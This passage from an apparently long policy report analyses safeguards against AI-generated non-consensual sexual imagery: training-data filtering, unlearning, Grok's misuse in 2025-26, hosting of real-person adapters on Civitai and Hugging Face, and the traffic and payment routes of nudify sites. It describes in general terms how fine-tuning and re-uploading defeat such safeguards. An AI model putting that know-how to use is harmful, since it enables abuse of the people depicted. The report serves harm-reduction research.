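where *t*₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, *t*₂ is the time to generate and check one image, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success, such as 95 per cent. The user of a provider-run model usually cannot alter it, so *t*₁ drops out and the provider has to make *Q* large. It has some help in this, because it can see the failed attempts and suspend the account. The developer of an open model sees nothing after release and has to make *t*₁ large, ideally about as large as the time it would take to train a new model. Fine-tuning is at present far too quick and cheap for that.

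"No protection" is a fair verdict when the offender is willing to fine-tune. Creţu and colleagues considered people who seek child sexual abuse material, and assumed they were highly motivated and ready to share their work. The verdict is less accurate for a teenager who is curious about a classmate's photograph and gives up when the first tool fails. For that person, the relevant result is that nobody could generate the Pokémon without fine-tuning. But only one person has to do the fine-tuning. Once someone uploads an adapter that restores what the developer removed, everyone else only has to find and download it, at least until the host takes the file down.

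Filtering sexual content also does not stop the offender from supplying the victim's likeness, which is the other thing a fake needs. *Deepfakes on Demand* attributes the rapid growth of models of real people mainly to cheap fine-tuning, since 80 per cent of the models tagged "celebrity" on Civitai were LoRA adapters, including some for Flux, a newer open image model. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering did not significantly affect how well they could add a particular person to a model.

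Filtering children out of the training data also affects legitimate users. Some of the models trained this way became worse at drawing playgrounds and tended to make mothers look older. Filtering is most expensive for the developer when the model is already finished, because the model must then be trained again. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), which proposes a way of removing concepts from finished image models, notes that such retraining is expensive and that unsafe concepts often survive it.

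### Wan and nine other video models

By 2025 open models could make convincing video, and Kamachee and colleagues studied which ones people used for sexual content. They included all ten general-purpose video model families on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. After looking at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, they chose those that let them count results: three general and three sexual Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of material from Civitai. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that the family's sexual use is disproportionate.

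Wan 2.x, Alibaba's model family, had the largest share of sexual models and videos on Civitai. It accounted for 40 per cent of sexual hits on Reddit and 16 per cent of non-sexual hits, a ratio of 2.54. The corresponding shares were 62 and 41 per cent for models on Civitai and the archive, and 94 and 91 per cent for videos on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, but each has a ratio above 1 on only one of these three measures. LTX-Video's ratio is 2.33 for models and 0.04 on Reddit. Only Wan's ratio is above 1 on all three, and it is barely above 1 for Civitai videos, where Wan dominates sexual content mainly because it accounts for most videos of any kind.

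Search hits are a rough proxy for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues avoided looking for non-consensual images and assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for sexual images of real people. That is plausible, but much of what they counted may show invented characters or consenting adults. A search for a short name such as "Wan", "Cosmos" or "mochi" can also pick up unrelated posts. On Civitai, they used explicit search words to count sexual videos but an empty search to count ordinary ones. Their counts also miss videos that people make at home and never post. But a different kind of evidence, Cui and colleagues' tracing of 4chan videos, also pointed mostly to Wan.

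Wan also makes it harder to treat Stable Diffusion 2 as proof that filtering works. In one sentence of its technical report for Wan 2.1, Alibaba says it scored all its training data for inappropriate content and filtered it. The company did not answer a request for details from Kamachee and colleagues. It may have removed only the most explicit material, its detector may have missed a great deal, or fine-tuning may have put back what the filter removed. A developer's statement that it filters its data means little without the threshold, the detector's error rate and some test of the finished model.

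### Safeguards after training

A developer can also use unlearning, which is further training that suppresses a particular ability in an already trained model, such as drawing nudity. Unlearning costs much less than starting again with cleaner data, but users can partly undo most methods with unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning. It can also damage harmless abilities. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of skin, which looks much the same in portraits and pornographic pictures, so a model trained hard to forget pornography may get worse at portraits.

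Newer methods are designed to make the forgetting last. Kamachee and colleagues cite one by Abdalla and others that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while the model could still learn from harmless ones. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four such methods on artists' styles and image classification, and found that modest departures from the fine-tuning their designers expected greatly weakened the protection and sometimes removed it. They did not test nudity or Abdalla's method, so a more robust method may exist. As of late 2026, a developer has no good reason to promise that an open image model will stay safe once others fine-tune it.

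By testing a model, a developer can at least learn how bad the problem is. Testers usually send the finished model a series of requests and examine the results. For an open model, this leaves out the most likely route to misuse, which is fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues argue that testers should fine-tune the model as an offender would and then measure what it can do. A developer can also learn from a staged release, in which it first offers the model as a service, watches how people misuse it and makes changes, and only then publishes the parameters.

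Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of the ten video models to see which of these measures the developers mentioned.

| Safeguard | Cost to an offender who has the open model | What the developers of the ten video models disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Must fine-tune the model, or find someone else's adapter | One sentence from Alibaba; an email from CogVideoX's developers without details |
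| Unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning | More fine-tuning, by an uncertain amount | Nothing |
| Testing | None directly, but it can lead to other safeguards or a decision not to publish | Tests for sexual content on Cosmos; an email about CogVideoX; no tests under fine-tuning |
| Staged release | Has to wait, and meanwhile can use the model only under the developer's eye | Nothing |
| Licence terms | None unless somebody enforces them | Five of ten prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery |

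Licence terms are the cheapest measure for a developer and the one the researchers found most often. Developers may have safeguards that the researchers missed, since they read only documents available in English and several of the developers are based in non-English-speaking countries. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, and only CogVideoX's replied. Companies have some reason not to describe their safeguards in detail, because doing so gives critics something to criticise. As a result, nobody outside these companies can check whether models with more safeguards are abused less, a comparison that would settle most of the questions raised by Stable Diffusion.

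### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is run by its provider, xAI, which has built it into the social network X, where users can address it in public posts. From late December 2025, people used its image editor on photographs that women had posted of themselves. Someone would reply to the picture and ask Grok to change the woman's clothes or pose, and others would add more degrading requests underneath. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a stranger could find the photograph, alter it and circulate the result on one platform. In script terms, the offender acquired the source material and the tool, made the image and published it in a single reply, and one company was in a position to intervene at every step.

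Kamachee and colleagues cite a researcher's count of 7,751 sexualised images from Grok in one hour on 8 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, linking to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Grok had looked less worrying than Wan in November 2025, when Kamachee and colleagues sampled Reddit. Its video generator then accounted for 12.7 per cent of the sexual discussions, with a ratio of only 0.58. Measurements of misuse can go out of date as soon as a provider adds a feature.

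On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying users. This made requests more expensive and tied them to a payment, which raises the risk of identification, but subscribers could still get images. Five days later the company added safeguards against "undressing" edits. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harms, counts over 428,000 public posts on X from 1 November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. About 33,000 were posted in February and about 15,000 in March, which leaves some 380,000 from November to January, most of them between the end of December and 11 January.

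The restrictions probably account for some of the fall in requests. ISD says that Grok appears to have stopped producing what these posts ask for, which leaves users little reason to keep asking. But most of the posts date from before 12 January, so the surge may have been ending before the second, stricter measure took effect. The surge also coincided with the peak of media attention, and some users were presumably copying what they had read about. Their interest would then have faded along with the news. Requests more than halved again between February and March without any new restriction in ISD's account, which looks more like fading interest or slow discouragement than the direct effect of a rule.

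The count could also have fallen without users giving up. X may have deleted posts or suspended accounts before ISD collected its data. Users may have changed their wording so that ISD's search missed their requests, or moved to a nudify service or to Grok's own website, where requests are not public. The count covers requests, not images, so the number of images could have fallen much faster than the number of posts. Daily figures around 9 and 14 January would help, as would the share of requests Grok fulfilled and the later behaviour of the accounts it refused. xAI should be able to work out all of these from its own records.

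### What a provider can do after release

Whatever caused the fall, xAI could change Grok for every user at once, so nobody could keep using the December version. Stability AI could only offer Stable Diffusion 2 as an alternative to version 1, and users who disliked it ignored it. A provider can also charge for a feature, withdraw it, or limit it to accounts whose owners it can identify. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI went further in July 2026 and sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. The developer of an open model may never learn the name of someone who misuses it in this way.

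xAI had all of these powers in December 2025 but did not use them until after a public outcry. Kamachee and colleagues say that the company had intentionally allowed Grok's video generator to produce sexual content, which few leading providers do. Virginia and Oregon have since sued Musk's companies, arguing that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The courts have not yet decided either case.

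xAI was slower with the images that already existed. ISD could still find sexualised pictures from December on X in late March. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed an investigation by the magazine Wired, which had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Blocking new requests does nothing for a victim whose picture is still online, and a provider that hosts its own output can remove it without waiting for anyone else. Copies that users have saved elsewhere are out of its reach, just as they are for the developer of an open model.

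### Are safeguards futile once one capable model is public?

Many people doubt that safeguards on new open models achieve anything. Stable Diffusion 1 and Wan are already on an unknown number of private computers, and developers cannot remove them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that many older models trained on unfiltered data are still easy to obtain. A careful developer therefore pays for filtering and loses users, as Stability AI apparently did, while offenders keep using the models they already have.

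Nudify services strengthen the objection. According to ISD, they typically run on general-purpose open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The operator needs only one model that works, and an operator with some skill and a financial motive can put up with a lot of fine-tuning to get it. Thousands of customers with no skill can then use the service without handling the model themselves, so making the model harder to misuse has little effect on them.

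Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that safeguards do not have to stop everyone. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles deter less determined people. They compare this with online piracy, where films remain available to anyone who looks hard enough. Smith (2023) nevertheless concluded that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Danaher (2017) concluded that people moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

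The parallel is good evidence that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it has limits. A person who cannot find a pirated film can buy the film, whereas there is no lawful way to buy a fake nude of a classmate. The lack of a substitute could make people give up sooner or search harder. The piracy measures also made existing material harder to find, which search engines, app stores and model hosts can do too. Evidence from those measures therefore supports action by these companies more directly than it supports data filtering, which is meant to make a new product less capable. The 11 to 14 per cent rise in sales was also modest, and a comparable fall in synthetic intimate imagery would spare many people but not most victims.

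Medeiros and colleagues found unmet requests for images on 4chan. Many people there had not made the image they wanted, although capable open models had been public for some time, so public access to the models was evidently not enough for them.

Safeguards on new models can also matter because models improve. Offenders who could have stayed with older video generators moved to Wan, presumably because it gave better results. If the developer of the next, more realistic model makes sexual use difficult, the old models will still work, but fakes may remain easier to recognise for longer. This depends on how good the best unprotected alternative is. A careful developer achieves a great deal if it is the only one at the frontier, but little if a competitor releases an equally good model without safeguards. The objection that safeguards are futile is therefore strongest for still images, where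 capable models have circulated since 2022, and weaker for models not yet released.

Early choices also have lasting effects. The LAION collection came out in March 2022, but its maintainers did not publish a cleaned version until August 2024, after developers had trained many models on the original. Kamachee and colleagues see this as a reason for developers to act early. It also illustrates the objection, since people still use those models.

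### The case for open release

None of this makes open models a mistake, since they let people outside a few large companies use and adapt a powerful technology. Illustrators and small firms can run them without paying a provider or sending it their work. Researchers also depend on them. Creţu and colleagues needed an open model to show what fine-tuning does to a perfect filter, as did Li and colleagues to find the weakness in immunization. Outsiders could not have run comparable experiments on Grok, because xAI controls what they can see. Kamachee and colleagues strongly criticize careless releases, but they do not propose banning powerful open models and think more of them are probably inevitable.

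Some people also make sexual images lawfully, of themselves, of consenting partners or of nobody real. They need nearly the same capability as an abuser, so a developer that removes it removes it for both. A provider can at least try to tell them apart by asking who is in the photograph, but an open model's developer has to decide in advance for everyone. Reasonable developers could differ about whether to remove nudity altogether. The case against testing how a model behaves after fine-tuning before releasing it, or against publishing what the data filter removed, seems weaker, since neither restricts lawful users.

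Safeguards are harder for small developers to provide, however. A company as large as Alibaba could offer a video model as a monitored service for a few months before publishing it. A university group may lack the money to run such a service and the staff to review its logs, so requiring staged release from everyone would mostly prevent academics from publishing their models.

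## Civitai and Hugging Face as hosts of models of real people

A developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, but most people get their models from a few websites, which decide what to list. Someone who wants to fake a sexual image of a real person on their own computer needs a capable model and the victim's likeness, which often comes as a LoRA adapter named after the victim.

Making an adapter involves collecting photographs, installing software, learning to use it and probably failing a few times. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, found adapters made from as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial advertising results in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, though that presumably excludes the time spent collecting photographs and learning the software. With a ready-made adapter, the user only has to search for a name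 and download a file. Sample pictures show how well the adapter works, and Kamachee and colleagues note that Civitai also carries instructions and recommended settings.

### What the Oxford study counted

The Oxford researchers collected every model that uploaders to Civitai had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded a single model. One account had uploaded 975.

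The study's best-known figure, that 96 per cent of the models of identifiable people depict women, comes from a separate, smaller count. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, dropped those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged that about 2,080 depicted identifiable people. Civitai hosted 1,884 and Hugging Face 197.

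Download counts are a poor measure of abuse, because one person may try a file once and delete it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Sexual intent is also hard to infer from a listing. Of the celebrity models, 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags out. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not check what the models produce. They also could not see adapters that people keep to themselves or trade privately. Those probably include most adapters of classmates and former partners, whom few strangers would search for.

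Money does not seem to have motivated the uploaders much. Tips for all the celebrity models totaled about $1,500, or about four cents per model. Civitai also let users offer payment for a specific model or image through a feature called Bounties. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for content depicting a real person, 289 of them for content depicting a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. The average payment for a bounty of any kind was around $5 or $6.

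### The ban of May 2025 and the archive

Until 2025, Civitai's rules mainly covered what visitors could see on the site. Civitai allowed an adapter of a named actress as long as the sample images were not sexual, regardless of how people used it after downloading it. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Civitai also had a notice for pages involving real people, with a rule that only non-sexual images were allowed and a way for the person depicted to request removal. This notice was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests.

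Payment companies then began to press Civitai for changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find. On 19 May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on notice (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). Despite its concessions, Civitai still lost its payment processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and it told users the same week that it would stop taking card payments on Friday 23 May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports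 that the site also announced a ban on all models of real people that Friday.

In a statement quoted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai cited the new Act and an "increasingly strict regulatory landscape". The timing suggests that the loss of card payments mattered more. It took effect within days, while the Act's removal duties did not start until 19 May 2026, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*. Those duties also concern images, not the files used to make them. Still, both pressures came in the same week, so nobody can say what either would have achieved alone.

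According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users started organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban, when Civitai first signalled changes earlier in May. They worked faster after Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before their models disappeared. Volunteers downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 in mid-July.

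Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. But the models were still there over a week after 404 Media's report, many with explicit file names, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer to report such content to the company. Transformer sent a list of web addresses, and by 24 July Hugging Face had removed only some of the listed models and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. One of the remaining files was a video model whose description referred to a film that an actress had made at 15.

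### Displacement, as far as anyone can tell

This is at least partly a case of displacement, in which one host bans the models and another ends up with them. But 5,000 models are only about a seventh of the number that the Oxford researchers counted on Civitai five months before the ban, and uploading presumably continued in the meantime. If nobody saved the rest, the ban removed most of the collection from public view.

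That probably overstates the ban's effect. Archivists may well have started with the models people wanted most, and these account for a disproportionate share of downloads. The 100 most popular celebrity models were 0.3 per cent of the total but accounted for nearly 10 per cent of downloads. Models and users also moved to sites other than Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues used a separate website that archives Civitai's models to evade moderation. Many users moved to another host, which announced its own restrictions on depicting real celebrities that July, again under pressure from payment companies. People also kept the adapters they had already downloaded.

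Some models on Hugging Face did not come from the archive. One that Transformer found, which sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been there for almost five months, so somebody uploaded it well before Civitai's ban. The 197 models in the Oxford count had been there since at least December 2024.

The move to Hugging Face made things somewhat less convenient for users. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, and combined search, sample images, comments and paid requests on one site. On Hugging Face, many of the adapters sat in folders among other files. However, somebody built a public search tool for the archive that linked directly to the copies, so casual users did not have to look through the folders. Transformer found the copies without difficulty.

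It is unknown whether fewer people made sexual fakes as a result. The celebrity models on Civitai had averaged roughly 570,000 downloads a month up to December 2024, and Hugging Face publishes monthly download figures, so a before-and-after comparison could have shown whether demand moved to Hugging Face with the files. But it would have missed people who trained their own adapters or switched to a nudify service.

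### Rules and enforcement in late 2026

Civitai still has the simpler rule, a ban on models of real people with or without consent. There is little evidence of how well it enforces the ban, because both large counts of the site's content stop before it took effect. However, Ghosh and colleagues report that bounties for models of real people, including sexual ones, were still on the site when they wrote their paper, published in January 2026. Some of these may have been old pages that nobody had deleted, but leaving them up is also a failure of enforcement.

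Hugging Face's rule still depends on consent, and its enforcement remains inconsistent. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported tools on the site explicitly meant for making fake nudes of sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. WIRED found similar pages in July and got no answer to its many questions about moderation.

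The most detailed evidence concerns Spaces, small web apps that let visitors run a model in the browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the source code of the most popular Spaces that generate images or video. Only 3 per cent of these Spaces checked the finished images, and none checked the requests or the uploaded photographs. The researchers then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed person, and seven undressed the person.

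They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which always returned an error message, and recorded what visitors asked for. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73 per cent were sexual. Most of these, about 61 per cent of all requests, were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Among the sexual requests, 6.7 per cent concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high, because every request failed and some visitors presumably tried again in different words. The researchers deliberately kept no data that would show how many people were involved. Visitors whom other services had refused may also be especially likely to try an unfamiliar one. The figure is good evidence that people look for this on Hugging Face, but it isn't a reliable measure of how many of its users do.

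An image editor on a Space needs one photograph and no adapter, so a ban on named adapters does not affect it. Recognisable people appeared in 3.6 per cent of requests, whereas celebrities dominate the adapters on Civitai. Hugging Face also supplies the computing for Spaces, so it is involved at the execution step, much like the operator of a provider-run model. The few Spaces that checked their output mostly used the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, which visitors cannot switch off.

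Officials responded to the findings within days. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the French police's reporting service Pharos, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. US Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company to ask how it reviews tools, how many it had removed and how a victim can report one. She noted that Hugging Face had admitted a "gap" in the safeguards some developers use, but had also said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

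The company may be right about that, since each Space's author writes its code and there may be no single point at which to install a filter. But a host can also test Spaces from the outside. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that does this automatically and identifies Spaces that can produce such images. Hugging Face could then require their authors to add a filter, which seems more proportionate than deleting seven of the nine leading image editors.

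### What the hosts could have done in 2025

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the sequence of events, because neither host tried most of these measures at the time.

| Measure | Host | Likely effect on the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the models on the day of the announcement | Civitai | Considerable, though copying had already begun |
| Access gates, such as limits on bulk downloads | Civitai | Slower copying, and fewer models saved before the deadline |
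| Search limits | Both | Little, because the archive had its own search tool |
| Screening uploads by name and description | Hugging Face | Large for files with explicit names |
| Matching uploads against removed files | Both together | Large for exact copies |
| Suspending prolific uploaders | Hugging Face | Large, because a few accounts held much of the material |
| Acting on reports | Hugging Face | Small and late, limited to the files reported |

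Suspending accounts would have been the easiest of these measures for Hugging Face. Transformer found that a few users had uploaded much of the celebrity material, and one of them mentioned the archive project in their profile. A moderator could have suspended these accounts without examining thousands of files. The users could have opened new accounts, but would have had to upload everything again.

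Matching relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash, so a host can check each upload's hash against those of files already removed. This works well against a mass re-upload, because archivists generally want faithful copies. It can't detect new adapters, and altered copies need other methods. Hugging Face would also have needed a list from Civitai and enough trust in Civitai's judgement to act on it. But once the archive had a public search tool, Hugging Face could have used it to find the files.

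Screening by name and description is less exact, but the bounty study gives some idea of how it might perform. Ghosh and colleagues had a language model pick out requests for real people, and a person then checked its choices. The model was wrong about 16 of the 315 requests it picked that had no explicit images, and about 7 of the 31 that did, for which it saw only the text. A moderation team could cope with error rates like these if people made the final decision. The study provides less information about how many requests the model missed.

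Civitai's record on child sexual abuse material also suggests that screening can work when a host takes it seriously. The Oxford researchers found no models built to produce photorealistic images of children, and they cite Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material. Some of that success may be due to fear of prison, which people who upload adapters of adult actresses have less reason to feel.

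Reporting leaves the work of finding models to the people they depict. A woman with a few thousand Instagram followers has no reason to search a model host for her name, and if she does, she may not learn much from a file name without a sample image. Reports are still necessary for private individuals, who would not be on any list of celebrities, but reports could not have kept up with thousands of uploads in a few weeks.

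### Why moderating models is difficult

Well before these events, Gorwa and Veale (2023) described moderating models as a difficult policy problem. An adapter is a file of numbers, so a moderator can't tell what it does by looking at it, as they could with a picture. Running it to find out could produce the images that the rule prohibits. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to examine a model without generating anything, but says that the approach still needs controlled experiments.

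Many models also have both lawful and abusive uses. Some people visited AI Forensics' Spaces to remove a background or restore an old photograph, but the same tools could also be used for abuse. Hugging Face has the same problem with language models stripped of their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October the company removed one such model marketed for cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions, without explaining why. A named adapter is an easier case because its main purpose is to reproduce one person.

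Screening adapters by name can miss models of real people. The Oxford researchers found adapters that named a television character instead of the actor who played the part, and fictional characters are among the most common subjects on Civitai. A photorealistic adapter of such a character may effectively be a model of the actor. Strict screening would also encourage uploaders to use vaguer names. That would weaken the screening, but it would also make the adapters harder for other people to find, which is part of the purpose of screening.

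Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026, far too many for people to review. But at the time of the Oxford study, only about 50,000 of its 1.2 million models, or roughly 4 per cent, turned text into images. Screening could start with those and with the accounts that upload many of them, so the total number of models is a weaker excuse for not screening than it first appears.

Consent is the hardest problem because a model file doesn't show whether the person depicted agreed to it. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which users said that the person was themselves or their spouse. In one, the user said so only after others had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could check these claims, and a spouse who had not agreed would have had no way to know about the request. The Oxford researchers suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before listing a model. Hosts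 would then have to check identities and store sensitive documents, which would create privacy risks for the people the rule is meant to protect. Civitai's blanket ban removes the need to check consent, but it also prevents performers and artists from sharing models of themselves there.

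## How nudify websites find users and take payment

Customers of a nudify website never download a model, so rules about which models a model-hosting platform may list do not affect them. The site's operator handles the model and depends on other companies for a web address, web hosting, visitors and payment processing. Any of those companies can stop dealing with the operator, whatever model the site uses.

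### The operator's script and the user's

| Stage | Operator | User | Who else could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Decides what to sell and to whom | Chooses a victim | Hardly anyone |
| Acquisition | Builds on a model or rents access to one; obtains a domain, hosting, login and payment services | Finds a site and a photograph | Domain registrars, hosting companies, login providers, search engines |
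| Execution | Recruits affiliates, processes uploads, collects money | Uploads the photograph, pays, then keeps the image, shows it or makes threats with it | Payment companies, websites that carry affiliates' links |
| Exit | Withdraws the money; replaces lost domains | Hides the traces or leaves the image in circulation | Registrars, cryptocurrency companies, platforms that remove images |

The operator's script is a loop. An operator who loses a domain returns to the acquisition stage, gets a new domain and tries to move existing customers to it.

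Some operators resell access to another site's image generator instead of running their own model. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudify websites and found that five sold this access, for $20 to $299, to buyers who could offer it under another brand. Closing one such supplier could interrupt several sites that look independent.

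Gibson and colleagues could create accounts on 17 of the sites, but only one site let them delete the account. They found no information about what operators do with uploaded photographs. Operators may therefore still have evidence against customers, and pictures of victims, long after the customers stop using the site.

### How many sites there are

ISD identified 181 nudify websites in March 2026 by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo, following links from the sites it found, and collecting more links from social media posts. Its researchers checked by hand that each site offered a way to make sexualised images from an uploaded photograph, but they did not make any images themselves. SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic, put the sites' combined audience at just over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The largest site had over 9 million.

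These figures are modelled estimates, and SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the sites. ISD probably added up the figures for individual sites, in which case someone who visited three sites was counted three times. The list also includes face-swapping and general image-editing sites without adequate safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably wanted an ordinary edit. On the other hand, ISD could only list sites that were easy to find, so it missed any that spread by private invitation.

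The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) thinks the market has grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 services. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The market may well have grown, but these totals are poor evidence of it. The 2026 list has almost six times as many sites as the 2025 list but only about twice the traffic, as one would expect when a longer list includes many small sites. Measuring growth would require tracking the same services over time, even when they change names.

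### Where the visits come from

ISD also looked at how people reached the ten most popular sites, which had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from ISD's figures.

| Source | Visits (millions) | Share of all visits | Share if direct visits are shared out among the other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 | 52.5% | – |
| Search engines (unpaid results) | 40.3 | 25.0% | 53% |
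| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% | 8% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 | 2.7% | 6% |

If search engines removed every route to nudify websites, visits would fall by 25 per cent, assuming that nobody found another way in. On the same assumption, removing all links on other websites would cut visits by 16 per cent, and removing all links on social media would cut them by less than 4 per cent. Even if direct visits were the only source left, more than half of the traffic would remain.

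That calculation leaves out how direct visitors first learned the web address. Someone who finds a site through a search engine and returns four times from a bookmark produces one search visit and four direct ones, but might have made none of them without the search. If every direct visitor first arrived by one of the other routes, and in the same proportions, search accounts for 53 per cent of visits in the long run. The share could be higher if people who arrive by search return more often than others.

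The true figure for search could also be below 25 per cent, because some people use a search engine to reach a site they already know and would get there anyway. Traffic data that separated first visits from later ones would narrow the range considerably, as would search companies' records of what people typed.

The small share for social media is also uncertain. YouTube sent the ten sites 1.82 million visits, X 1.3 million and Reddit 691,000, whereas earlier research had stressed communities on 4chan, Telegram and Discord. ISD's figures do not rule out the earlier view, because analytics companies generally class a visit as direct when they cannot see which page it came from, including many visits from links in messaging apps.

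Search engines still look like the best place to keep people from finding nudify tools. ISD found links to these tools on the first page of results on all three search engines it tried. Many led to articles recommending particular tools, including one on a website about crochet. A search company that removed only the nudify sites from its results would still show these articles. It would also have to check reputable websites. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report by Patane, found that promoters had planted documents on dozens of government and university websites, which search engines tend to trust. The administrators of those websites can also remove the documents.

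Google and Microsoft can evidently recognise when a user is looking for nudify apps. ISD asked six chatbots for a list of these apps and all six refused, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but the two companies' search engines supplied the links. Grok also refused, although Patane saw it recommend services by name in replies on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that 47 US state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in 2025, asking them to steer users away from these tools and display warnings. ISD's later searches suggest that the letter changed little.

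People often post links to nudify websites because they earn money from them. Eight of the 20 operators in Gibson and colleagues' sample ran affiliate programmes, which give promoters a share of what the customers they refer spend. Disclosed shares ranged from 25 to 50 per cent. Five operators also gave ordinary users two or three free images for each new customer they referred. One large service claims to have paid affiliates $2.6 million, though Patane could not verify this. At 40 per cent, the top commission ISD reports for such a programme, that would imply at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates.

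A generous commission suggests that operators find customers hard to get. It also gives affiliates a financial reason to replace links that search engines remove, as long as the operator can still pay them.

### What the sites offer and what they ask about consent

Gibson and colleagues looked at fewer sites than ISD but in more detail. They collected site names from non-profit organisations and articles ranking nudify tools until they stopped finding new ones. This gave 24 sites, four of which had gone offline by July 2024. They went through the remaining 20 as a new customer would, recording what each page offered. They bought nothing and uploaded no photographs, because they did not want to give anyone's picture to the operators. Their results therefore describe what operators advertise, which may be better than what customers get.

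Eighteen of the 20 sites advertised automatic undressing. Of the other two, one employed people to make the images with AI tools, and one swapped faces. Nine sites could also place the person pictured in a sexual scene. Nineteen specialised in images of women.

Ten operators required the consent of the person in the photograph in their terms of service. Seven of the ten also mentioned consent where a customer was likely to see it, during an age check or before making an image. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* that none verified it. Seven operators required in their terms of service that the person shown be an adult.

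Even a prominent notice about consent is unlikely to remove a customer's excuse if the same page offers to undress "your girlfriend". A consent notice in the terms of service mainly gives the operator something to cite if a victim complains.

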